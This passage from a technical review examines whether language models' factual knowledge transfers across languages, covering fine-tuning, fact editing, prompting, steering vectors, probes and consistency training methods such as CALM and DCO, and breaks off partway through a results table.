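If accuracy rose from 50 to 70 percent in English and from 40 to 60 percent in French (invented numbers), the gap between the languages would still be 10 points, even though the entire gain had transferred.

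The invented authors are a better choice than Harry Potter, who certainly already appeared in the models' training data. But Chua and colleagues scored the answers by their word overlap with a correct English answer, so a correct answer in French would have scored poorly. They chose this method because the fine-tuned models tended to answer in English whatever the language of the question.

They also tested knowledge the models already had by mixing languages within multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8 percent in English to 68.6 percent when the question and options were in randomly chosen languages. Part of this kind of loss occurs because models tend to avoid options in an unexpected language. The models did especially badly when only the correct option was in another language, but better than on the all-English test when only a wrong option was.

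Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text that switched between languages raised the models' Harry Potter quiz scores in several languages, although a keyword search found no Harry Potter characters or spells in that text. This suggests that the models already contained some of the answers they had previously failed to give.

### Fine-tuning on recent events

In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) collected 30 films, 30 music videos and 20 sports matches too recent for the models to have read about. All dated from January to August 2025, at least six months after the newest model's training text ended. They asked each model to summarize every item and dropped any it recognized. They then fine-tuned the models for five passes on documents in one of five languages, and tested them with four-option questions in all five languages. One question was about the final score of a baseball game between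 the Los Angeles Dodgers and the Toronto Blue Jays.

The models' transfer scores, calculated as in ECLeKTic, ranged from 56.7 to 74.7 percent. Guo and colleagues see substantial room for improvement, but guessing limits how high the score can go. Suppose a model has learned a share *k* of the facts and guesses independently in each language on the rest. Even if everything it learned transfers, the expected score is only

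$$\frac{k+(1-k)/16}{k+(1-k)/4}$$

The denominator is the accuracy in the source language, which can be estimated from the published scores. The table compares the actual transfer scores with this expected value, in percent. All figures except the actual scores were calculated for this report.

| Model | Right in source language | Actual transfer score | Expected if all learned facts transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
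| Gemma 2 9B | 56 | 73.5 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 74.7 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 65.3 | 68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 39 | 56.7 | 61 |

The models seem to fail mainly at learning the facts in the first place. After five passes over the documents, they answered only about 40 to 55 percent of questions correctly in the documents' own language, where guessing would score 25 percent.

This doesn't show that transfer was nearly perfect, because guesses in different languages are probably not independent. Another question asks about the recurring theme in a love song's lyrics, and a model could choose "love and longing" in every language without having read the document. Such guesses would inflate the transfer score. The simplest correction would be to subtract what each model could answer before fine-tuning, but the scores don't include this correction.

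Sports results are harder to guess, and transfer scores for them were lower, at 47 to 64 percent. But the models had also learned fewer of them. Llama answered only about a third of the sports questions correctly in the source language, so most of its correct answers could have been luck.

Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Chinese than among English, French and Spanish, and the gap was largest in the weaker models. Transfer was often lower from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English, so a model's ability in the target language probably matters too. Larger models transferred more, though the gains shrank as size increased.

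The results make it unlikely that the model stores each language's facts completely separately, because a fact read only in French could then not help it answer a question in Japanese. They don't show how much knowledge the languages share, since the model may need only weak knowledge of a fact to pick the right answer from four options.

### Editing a fact in one language

When researchers edit a fact in a model, they can be sure that the new answer enters through one language. Early evidence came from a handful of cases, such as an edit that changed Steve Jobs's employer. Hu and colleagues tested the same question with 1,000 edits at a time.

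The results for Llama 3 8B need a baseline because the score gives partial credit for each correct token of the new answer. One of the editing methods, PMET, had almost no effect on this model, so its scores are roughly those of an unedited model. The table compares PMET with MEMIT, which did change the answers. All scores are in percent.

| Method and language of the edit | English | English, reworded | Chinese | Chinese, reworded |
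|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET, English | 19.6 | 19.0 | 43.2 | 43.1 |
| MEMIT, English | 75.5 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT, Chinese | 19.6 | 18.7 | 63.2 | 56.7 |

English edits appear to have had almost no effect in Chinese, and Chinese edits had none in English. The paper's transfer score for English edits, 58.9 percent (44.4 divided by 75.5), is misleading because the model scored almost as high in Chinese when the edits had failed.

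Rewording the question within the same language also weakened the edits, but much less than changing the language did. Measured above the PMET baseline, about a third of the effect remained after rewording in English and two thirds in Chinese (own calculation). Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't fully explain why the edits fail to transfer between languages. As with the earlier editing experiments, this failure is only weak evidence that the model stores facts separately for each language.

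Verma and colleagues tested more languages with AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect the model's other knowledge. When they edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English, the edits succeeded 97 percent of the time in English, 90 percent in German, 59 percent in Hindi, 58 percent in Chinese and 54 percent in Urdu. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the original. A model that did not know the original fact in Urdu might pass this test about half the time without any edit, so 54 percent may mean that almost nothing transferred.

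The researchers attribute the failures mainly to a difference in direction between the change an English edit makes inside the model and the change a Hindi edit would make. To check whether they had edited the wrong layer, they chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts, but this reduced the mismatch only slightly.

They also tried to predict the change needed in the other language, $r_2$, from the English change, $r_1$. Their best predictor explained less than 4 percent of the variation for any language. If $\eta$ is the share that $r_1$ cannot explain, any correction *f* that uses only the English change leaves an average squared error of at least

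$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r_2-\alpha f(r_1)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(r_2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the English change that reaches the other language. (This assumes that $\alpha$ itself gives no further information about $r_2$.) With $\eta$ at about 0.96 or more, such a correction can do very little. One that also used the translated question could do better.

This mechanism explains only a small part of the models' behavior. The size of the internal mismatch had a rank correlation of 0.11 to 0.22 with how much worse an English edit performed than one made in the target language. Making the internal representations more similar across languages helped in Urdu and Chinese but not in German or Hindi. With ROME, the share of edits that succeeded rose from 46.7 to 59.2 percent in Urdu and from 33.6 to 39.5 percent in Chinese. But the change also made the model 4 to 8 points less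 accurate on a separate test of language understanding.

### How often and how early the model meets a fact

The amount of exposure differs widely between these experiments. The Harry Potter models were trained on their documents once, and the models that learned about recent events were trained on theirs five times. In the Persian experiment, the English text mentioned the typical internationally known subject about 196,000 times. An edit changes the model until it completes one sentence with a new answer. A low score after one pass may mean that the model failed to learn the fact, while a low score after thousands of mentions is better evidence of a barrier between languages.

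More repetition does not necessarily remove that barrier. Blum and colleagues trained tiny models for 100 passes through text about invented people, and some still failed on many facts when the language changed. Neither training ten times longer nor adding ten times as many facts helped. Stating more of the facts in both languages helped, and so did using more sentence patterns. In the Persian experiment, facts about frequently mentioned subjects transferred better, but those subjects presumably also appeared in more varied sentences, so variety may explain part of the benefit.

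The models began to differ early in training. To track this, Blum and colleagues defined a unification score,

$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

where *X* and *Y* are sets of internal representations of the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average similarity. A score near 1 means that changing the language matters no more than changing the wording. Models that later transferred poorly went through an early phase in which they grouped sentences by language more than by meaning.

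Fine-tuning starts after this phase, when the model already represents many meanings similarly across languages. A fact about a new film learned during fine-tuning may therefore transfer more easily than a fact learned near the start of training, even though the film appears only a few times in the training data.

Some kinds of fact can also transfer better than others within one model. One of the tiny models transferred every birth and death year but not every city, although it recalled both kinds of fact almost perfectly in the language it had learned them in.

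## Can the missing answer be recovered without retraining?

A model that answers a question wrongly in Hebrew may lack the fact or may only fail to produce it. Further training can't show which, because it may add the fact. Researchers have therefore tried to recover right answers without changing the weights, either by rewording the prompt or by altering the model's internal vectors as it runs. If the right answer then appears, the model must already have contained the fact, unless the answer was a lucky guess or the intervention supplied it.

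### Reasoning in another language

The simplest method is to prompt the model to translate the question into a pivot language, English, answer it, and translate the answer back. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares this with prompts that let the model choose a language, and with combining answers from many languages. With the most successful single prompt, the model considers where the fact comes from, then picks a language to answer in. The instructions are always in the language of the question. All six models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, transferred more knowledge with such methods. The table gives accuracy in percent.

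| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Reason in the language of the question | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Translate into English | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Use the source language, named in the prompt | – | 51.0 |
| Think about the fact's origin, then choose a language | 70.4 | 53.1 |
| Combine answers from all the test's languages | 72.3 | 54.0 |
| Choose a language 13 times and combine the answers | 75.0 | 59.3 |

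With the same compute per question, models gained about 16 points on CLIKE and 15 on ECLeKTic when they considered where the fact originated and chose a language to reason in, compared with 7 and 6 when they reasoned in the language of the question. English was a useful pivot language but not the best one. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests of Llama 2 and BLOOM, translation lowered accuracy, perhaps because those older models translate badly.

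According to the study, most of the gain comes from the change of language rather than the reasoning, but the prompts also differ in other ways. For a question already in English, "translate into English" and "reason in the language of the question" should be equivalent, yet their scores on CLIKE were 66.5 and 72.6 percent. Wording alone can therefore change the score by about six points.

Reasoning can also help regardless of its content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of hard factual questions, the model's accuracy was 26.2 percent with this filler and 20.6 percent with no reasoning. Related facts helped further. Gekhman and colleagues took a short list of them from the original reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt.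 The model then regained most of the benefit of reasoning. A prompt that makes a model think about a fact's origin may help partly by leading it to recall related facts.

The results for individual languages still support the study's conclusion. Choosing a language to reason in raised accuracy on CLIKE by 14 points for Japanese questions but only 3 for English ones, compared with reasoning in the language of the question. This reduced the accuracy gap between English and Japanese from 20.0 to 8.7 points (own calculation). If the benefit came only from better reasoning, the gains should have been more similar in the two languages.

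Letting the model choose the language also scored higher on ECLeKTic than telling it the source language, at 53.1 against 51.0 percent. The difference is small, and the act of choosing may have helped by bringing up related facts. In one of the study's examples, the model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz studied law. It answered the University of Buenos Aires when it went through English, but correctly answered the National University of La Plata when it chose Spanish.

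Another example is less convincing. A Japanese question asks which company built the Preconsa district, and the answer is a company called PRECONSA. The model misread the name as "Prikon" when it went through English, and found nothing. It restored the spelling when it went through Spanish and answered correctly, but it could have just repeated the name in the question.

These results are strong evidence that a model's weights contain many of the facts missing from its answers. They don't show that languages share a single store of facts, because a model that switches from Italian to Spanish may be using a separate Spanish store.

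### Agreement beyond accuracy

To separate added agreement from added accuracy, the same study sorts each pair of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. It then calculates how often the new method's answers would match if it changed only the mix of these three cases:

$$\text{expected agreement}=\sum_{s} P_{\text{old}}(\text{match}\mid s)\,P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

Here *s* is the case, and $P_{\text{new}}(s)$ is how often it occurs with the new method. On CLIKE, answers in two languages matched 49.8 percent of the time when the model answered directly and 74.1 percent when it combined answers from all 13 languages. The figure expected from better accuracy alone was 68.1 percent, so accuracy explains about three quarters of the rise and leaves 6.0 points unexplained. When the model used a single language of its choice, 4.3 points were unexplained. Both remainders were statistically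 significant.

The remaining increase in agreement is less welcome than it sounds, because it must come mainly from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Two right answers nearly always match, and a right answer almost never matches a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose that a new method gets both answers right in 60 percent of pairs, one right in 20 percent and neither right in 20 percent. If a fifth of the pairs with two wrong answers matched before, expected agreement is 64 percent (60 + 4). An observed figure of 70 percent would mean that half of such pairs now match.

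Combining languages makes such shared mistakes likely. Whether the question is in Japanese or Arabic, the model combines much the same answers from the same 13 languages. This makes the model more predictable, but it doesn't show that its knowledge in Japanese and Arabic has become more alike.

### Supplying the name in English

A smaller change is to leave the question in its own language and give the subject's name in English. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether names matter by having 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters translate the names in the KLAR facts between 17 languages. The better a model translated subjects' names between two languages, the more its correct answers in those languages tended to overlap, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model.

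This correlation doesn't show that names are the cause, because a model that handles Korean badly will probably do worse at both tasks. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10 percent of the time. But such complete failures were also rare in the better models. They made up only about 1 percent of the pairs that Gemma 3 12B did not answer correctly in both languages (own calculation). The criterion was lenient, since a model passed with one correct translation out of four.

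Changing the prompt gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues either replaced the subject's name with the English one or added the English name in brackets, for example "フランス (France)" in a Japanese question about France. The table shows average accuracy and the overlap between correct answers, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Name replaced | Name added | Overlap, original | Name replaced | Name added |
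|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 75 | 76 | 78 | 81 | 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71 | 75 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43 | 54 | 56 | 39 | 52 | 55 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 24 | 28 |

Adding the name worked better than replacing it in all 12 models, and questions in non-Latin scripts gained most. The larger OLMo models, which learned mainly from English text, improved more than any others. In the smallest OLMo model, replacing the name reduced the overlap, so an English name is not always enough for a model to use what it learned in English.

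These models answered without reasoning first, and an English name rarely contains the answer, so the gains are good evidence that the models already had the facts. But the added name removed only about 11 percent of Gemma 3 12B's errors, 17 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's and 23 percent of OLMo 2 13B's (own calculation). In Bandarkar and colleagues' test with original names, restoring the name also helped, but most of the gap remained.

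### Steering English answers toward another language

Researchers can also change a model's internal vectors directly. Lu and colleagues did this with a translation vector, which greatly improved answers in Chinese. They report that, among questions for which the right English answer had already formed inside the model, the vector raised the share of correct final answers from 40 to 68 percent.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* instead aims to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, whether or not those answers are better. Many of the questions have several acceptable answers. For example, the chess player Boris Spassky held French citizenship, but a model might reasonably name another country.

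To build the steering vector, the study finds questions on which the model's English and, say, German answers differ. It puts an answer typical of each language into an English multiple-choice prompt and runs the model once with each answer. If $a_L(p,c)$ is the internal vector at layer *L* for prompt *p* and answer *c*, the steering vector is the average difference

$$v_L=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c^+)-a_L(p,c^-)\right]$$

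where $c^+$ is the German-preferred answer, $c^-$ the English-preferred one and *D* the set of pairs. When the model later answers an open question in English, a multiple of $v_L$ is added to its vectors at layer *L*. The best layer and multiple differed by language, so the study searched 48 layers and 15 multiples for each.

The outcome measure compares the frequencies of repeated answers. If answer *a* has frequency $p_a$ in one language and $q_a$ in another, and $m_a$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

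$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a p_a\log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}+\tfrac12\sum_a q_a\log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a}}$$

The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the two languages have no answers in common. If the model answers France 80 percent of the time and Russia 20 percent in one language, and the reverse in the other, the distance is about 0.53. Small distances can arise by chance, since two sets of ten answers drawn from the same even split would differ by about 0.15 on average (own calculation). Without steering, the average distance between languages across four models ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean.

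The table shows the distance between the model's English answers and its answers in the target language, on questions where they differed. It includes a much simpler method, which is prompting the model to take the perspective of a typical person who grew up in the country concerned.

| Target language | Unchanged | Steering vector | Prompt with a perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
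| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Both methods brought the answers closer together, but the Spanish changes were not statistically significant, with only about 25 test subjects per language. Steering also changed answers that needed no correction. In one configuration, the Spanish vector worsened the results for 234 ordinary subjects and improved them for 58. The prompt changed ordinary answers very little.

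An instruction in English is enough to bring out answers typical of German, so the model evidently had both sets of answers available. This fits the view that conflicting accounts cause some disagreements, but we can infer little from it about questions with one right answer, such as Rashed Al Shashai's country.

### Reading and rotating truth judgments

In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge that a model has but does not express. They gave eight models 1,500 true and false claims, such as "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria", in eight languages and asked for the word TRUE or FALSE. Their main score is the probability that the model favors TRUE more strongly for a random true claim than for a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

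Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using only the model's internal vectors. A probe trained on this model scored 0.871 on Arabic claims it had not seen. The vectors thus contained much information that the model's answers did not reflect.

Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the information was there but pointed in a direction that the last layers do not use. In their invented illustration, the model's output depends only on the first number in a vector. True and false claims in English differ in that number, but in Arabic they differ only in the second, so the model can't tell them apart. Rotating the Arabic vectors by 90 degrees solves the problem. Their method, RoSh, does the same with real vectors by applying

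$$h \leftarrow (h-\mu_{\ell})R+\mu_{\text{en}}$$

where $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average vectors in the other language and in English. *R* is the rotation that best matches 750 claims to their English versions. RoSh applies this at up to three layers, and the other 750 claims serve as the test.

Besides the main score, the table gives directional consistency, the percentage of claims the model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. Like ECLeKTic's transfer score, it gives no credit for shared mistakes.

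| Model | Score in English | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | Directional consistency, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 71.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 | 89.5 | 91.5 |
| Average of all eight | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 84.3 | 87.7 |

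Llama 3.2 3B's Arabic score rose to 0.841, nearly its English level. Ahmad and colleagues report that RoSh closed 75 percent of the gap on average, but that average gives equal weight to large models whose gaps were already tiny. A rotation matched to the wrong English claims reduced the average score to 0.621, so the method doesn't work merely by disturbing the model.

The probe also made it possible to divide the average gap of 0.046 into two parts. The probe scored 0.026 lower outside English, which suggests that the models represent the truth of claims less clearly in other languages. The remaining 0.021 (the parts are rounded) arose because the models' answers fell further short of the probe in those languages than in English. By this estimate, a little over half of the gap is a weakness in what the models represent, which a rotation cannot repair.

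However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. It is trained on claims labeled true or false, and nearly three quarters of these claims concern twin cities, shared borders or official languages (own calculation). It could do well by learning, for example, that countries far apart seldom share a border. Even in English, the probe scored 0.066 higher than the models' own answers, so its score may partly reflect its own ability to classify these claims rather than what the models treat as true.

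RoSh is stronger evidence than the probe because the model's own last layers produce the improved answer. But the task may have exaggerated the original failure. The Arabic instruction asks for an English word, TRUE or FALSE, and a small model may have struggled more with the mix of languages than with the claims. On KLAR, which does not use these words, RoSh raised the accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by a smaller amount, 5.6 points on average.

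### Lucky guesses and facts that stay out of reach

The highest recovery figures count a question as solved if any one of several attempts is right. Such figures rise by luck alone. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of being right, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

On ECLeKTic, a single attempt in the language of the question was right for 44.6 percent of questions. Thirteen attempts in that language included a right answer for 71.6 percent, and 13 attempts in languages the model chose did so for 81.7 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from repetition, and about ten points came from the choice of language. Repetition can produce a right answer by chance, since a model choosing at random among ten plausible cities would name the right one at least once in 13 attempts about 75 percent of the time.

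Calderon and colleagues separately tested whether a model had stored a fact, which partly checks whether its correct answers after reasoning were luck. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Models also answered correctly after reasoning on some facts that had failed the storage test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the models may have inferred or guessed these answers, or that the test missed a stored fact.

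A failure to recover an answer is just as hard to interpret. For 18 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, none of the 13 attempts in chosen languages was right. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, most of the facts the model had learned from English text also could not be recovered in Persian. The unrecovered facts could be missing from the weights or tied to one language. But *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model's internal vectors identify the right answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. A fact may therefore be stored in the model even if no prompt elicits it.

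## Can training make the answers agree, and at what cost to truth?

Users have to apply a better prompt or a steering vector to every question, while training changes a model's weights once. Researchers have tried to make answers agree at each stage of training, from the choice of pretraining text to reinforcement learning. But training for agreement may spread errors as well as facts.

### Adding other languages to the training text

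Developers can mix another language into the pretraining text from the start, or continue training a finished model on text in that language. *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in early LLaMA models. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cities and historical figures, scaled so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches ChatGPT's score in English in 2023.

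| Model | Chinese training text | English | Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Neither approach | 79 | 7 | 42 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Continued training | 44 | 13 | 15 |
| LLaMA 2 | Mixed in | 92 | 40 | 56 |
| Chinese-LLaMA 2 | Mixed in, then continued training | 80 | 46 | 44 |

Continued training raised accuracy in Chinese by about 6 points but lowered it in the other languages by 12 to 35 points. LLaMA 2, which was trained on a mix of languages, shows far better results, but Chinese text probably explains little of its gain. It is a newer model that improved in every language, and hardly any of its training text was Chinese.

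Gao and colleagues' main conclusion is that multilingual training improves accuracy and agreement but not transfer. To test transfer, they fine-tuned models on 400 invented places. The models learned each place's name in two languages, and learned in English which of 20 invented continents it was on. The researchers then asked about the continent in the other language. After a correction for guessing, at most 2 percent of the facts the models had learned in English transferred to Chinese, with or without extra Chinese pretraining. The best result for German was 13 percent. Gao and colleagues infer that a model's answers agree across languages mostly because its training data contains the same facts in several languages.

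That now seems too pessimistic. A model had to translate both the place and the continent to answer. When the question asked for a founding year instead, transfer to German rose to 26 percent, though transfer to Chinese stayed at about 1 percent. In the later experiment that removed facts from Persian text, between a sixth and a third of the facts known in English transferred. Instruction tuning may also help more than Gao and colleagues found, since *CrossIn* (2024) reports that a cross-lingual form of it improved both accuracy and consistency.

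### Text that links languages directly

Some training methods teach the model which words in different languages mean the same thing. Ai and colleagues compared the encoder XLM-R with two variants: XLM-Align, which was also trained to match words with their translations, and XLM-R-CS, which was trained further on text that replaces names with their forms in other languages. Both variants were considerably more consistent than XLM-R, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. In XLM-R, agreement for dissimilar languages dropped in the middle layers, and training on the mixed-language text delayed this drop until later layers. Instruction tuning had much less effect, helping one family of models slightly, and it did not make Llama 3.1 8B more consistent.

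The test favors these two variants because it also replaces the name in an English sentence with its form in another language, and XLM-R-CS was trained on almost exactly this kind of sentence. Ai and colleagues measured agreement without checking whether the answers were right, so their results can't show whether accuracy fell. Chua and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, in which mixed-language text raised quiz scores, is better evidence that such text helps a model use what it has learned.

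Translations of whole passages have worked less well. Von Rad and colleagues continued training two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5, on 235 million tokens of TED talks, placing the translations of each passage one after another. OLMo 2 had been trained mainly on English text and Qwen 2.5 on many languages. The researchers conclude that this training mildly helps a monolingual model and harms a multilingual one.

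The small gain in consistency appeared only on multiple-choice questions. OLMo's RankC score rose by 1.3 points on von Rad and colleagues' own test and 1.5 on BMLAMA, with almost no change in accuracy. But when OLMo had to write its answers to the KLAR questions, its accuracy fell from 24.6 to 17.1 percent. Qwen's fell from 47.7 to 38.9 percent, and from 35.8 to 23.8 percent in languages absent from its later training on facts. Von Rad and colleagues think training on the talks disrupted how the models write answers without erasing their factual knowledge. This fits OLMo's results, but Qwen also lost 3 to 5 points on multiple-choice questions. A larger and more varied collection of translations might do less damage.

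### Training on preferred answers

Most recent methods act after pretraining and use the model's own answers. Many rely on preference training, in which each example pairs a preferred answer $y^+$ with a rejected one $y^-$. The most common version, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under the original model, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ limits how far the model drifts from the original.

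*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote across languages to choose the preferred answer without knowing the right one. The model answers each question three times each in English, Chinese and French. The most common answer becomes the preferred one in every language, and the others become rejected ones. On commonsense questions, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.1 to 57.6 percent in Chinese and from 73.1 to 74.1 percent in English. Its consistency score across six languages rose from 57.7 to 61.1 percent.

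*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses English as the reference instead. The model writes 30 answers per language, and the English answer most similar to the other English ones becomes the standard. In each other language, training favors the answer closest to this standard over the most distant one. For Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 58.8 to 65.1 percent in ten languages, and from 53.3 to 60.0 percent in the five languages left out of training.

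Direct Consistency Optimization (DCO), the method in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, doesn't pick a winner. It trains the model toward a combination of its own probabilities in two languages. If $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, and $x'$ and $y'$ their translations, the target is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_0(y\mid x)\,\cdot\,p_0(y'\mid x')^{\,w}$$

where *w* is the weight of the other language. With equal weights, both languages get the same target probabilities.

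Training a model to match a target that combines its answers across languages can raise accuracy because the more confident language counts for more. Qwen2.5-14B spread its probability much more evenly over the options when it was wrong than when it was right. If it matched the combined target perfectly, it would score 77.0 percent on the academic questions in MMMLU (a human-translated version of MMLU), compared with the original model's 72.5 percent in English.

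### How a wrong answer can spread

Suppose that a singer comes from Kenya, and that a model gives these probabilities (invented numbers):

| Language | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| English, French and German, each | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model's top answer is right only in Swahili, where it is "Kenya". In the other three languages it is "Tanzania", so three of the six language pairs agree. If a majority vote decides which answer to train toward, "Tanzania" becomes the preferred answer in Swahili and "Kenya" a rejected one. If training succeeds, all six pairs agree and accuracy falls from 25 percent to zero. Rewarding the model for matching its answers in the other languages has the same effect, because "Tanzania" in Swahili matches 2.4 of the other three answers on average and "Kenya" only 0.6.

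DCO gives the Swahili answer some protection. With Swahili and English at equal weight, the target probability for Kenya is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37 percent, so the wrong answer is still more likely. If the model gave Kenya a probability of 0.9 in Swahili, the target would be 69 percent, and training would favor the right answer in English too. But if the product covered all four languages, the Swahili probability would have to exceed about 98 percent for the target to favor Kenya, because the model makes the same mistake in the other three.

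Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferred answers in CALM are sometimes wrong. In one example, the question is what a farmer who can raise a good chicken isn't ready to "move up" to. The right answer is a cow, but the preferred answer was a rooster and the rejected one a hen. When they kept only examples whose preferred answer was right, the results were no better. They suggest that wrong examples can still teach a model to read a question more carefully. But removing them also left less training data, which could have canceled the benefit of cleaner examples.

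The DCO study compared its method with CALM on MMMLU in 12 languages. The table shows the changes in points.

| Model | RankC, CALM | English accuracy, CALM | Other languages, CALM | RankC, DCO | English accuracy, DCO | Other languages, DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
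| Gemma 3 12B | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 |

CALM raised agreement in all five models but lowered accuracy in most of them. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to near-random votes from languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, although this experiment excluded both. Llama 3.1 averaged only 46 percent accuracy outside English, so the majority answer may often have been wrong even without those two languages.

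DCO can also do harm when one language is much weaker. The same study aligned English with Swahili at three settings of the weights.

| Setting | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.4 | – | – |
| Equal weights | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili mostly fixed | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English mostly fixed | 56.6 | Slight gain | +4.2 |

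The setting with the highest agreement reduced accuracy the most. Keeping English mostly fixed avoids that loss but no longer protects facts that the model knows only in Swahili. In that setting, English has a weight of 10 in the Swahili target. Even if the model gave Kenya a probability of 0.9 in Swahili, Kenya's target probability would fall below one in 100,000 (own calculation). Average accuracy can still rise, because a general test contains few such facts.

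CM-Align has the same weakness. The English answers it used as the standard were correct for 90.8 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 81.0 percent for English answers chosen at random, so choosing the most typical answer filters out many errors. But a mathematics problem has the same answer everywhere, and the models were strongest in English. The most typical English answer to a question about Rashed Al Shashai could well be wrong.

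Training on known right answers is safer. In the DCO study, preference training on these answers raised both accuracy and agreement, and applying DCO afterwards raised agreement further with little change in accuracy. This approach requires labeled questions, and someone still has to decide which questions have a single right answer. The study warns that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

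### Four methods on the same facts

PolyFact, von Rad and colleagues' collection of 58,807 facts in 12 languages, allows a fairer comparison. It covers 14 relations from Wikidata, such as a person's citizenship or a building's architect, with four options per question. The researchers removed about 41 percent of their original facts as ambiguous or faulty. They found that a program could score 70 percent without reading the questions, by choosing the option that was most often the right answer to other questions. This method works in every language, so it would have made models look consistent. With new wrong options, the program scored 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

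They compared DCO and CM-Align with ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers and with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each fact, the model produces eight sets of 12 answers, one answer per language. Each set earns the reward

$$R=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell+b$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for anything else. The bonus *b* is 1 if all 12 answers are right. A model that is right in 11 languages therefore gains 2 points by correcting the last one. Training then makes the answers in sets with above-average rewards more likely.

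The researchers say that this focuses training on facts the model answers inconsistently across languages. As the formula stands, though, the training signal comes from differences between the eight sets. If the model answered correctly in English and incorrectly in Swahili in all eight sets, each set would receive the same reward, and the model would learn nothing about that fact.

The table shows results in percent. PolyFact accuracy is averaged over all 12 languages (own calculation), and the last two columns show accuracy on KLAR's open questions.

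| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy | RankC | All 12 languages right | All 12 give the same wrong answer | Open questions, trained languages | Open questions, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 44.4 | 57.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 24.6 | 13.3 |
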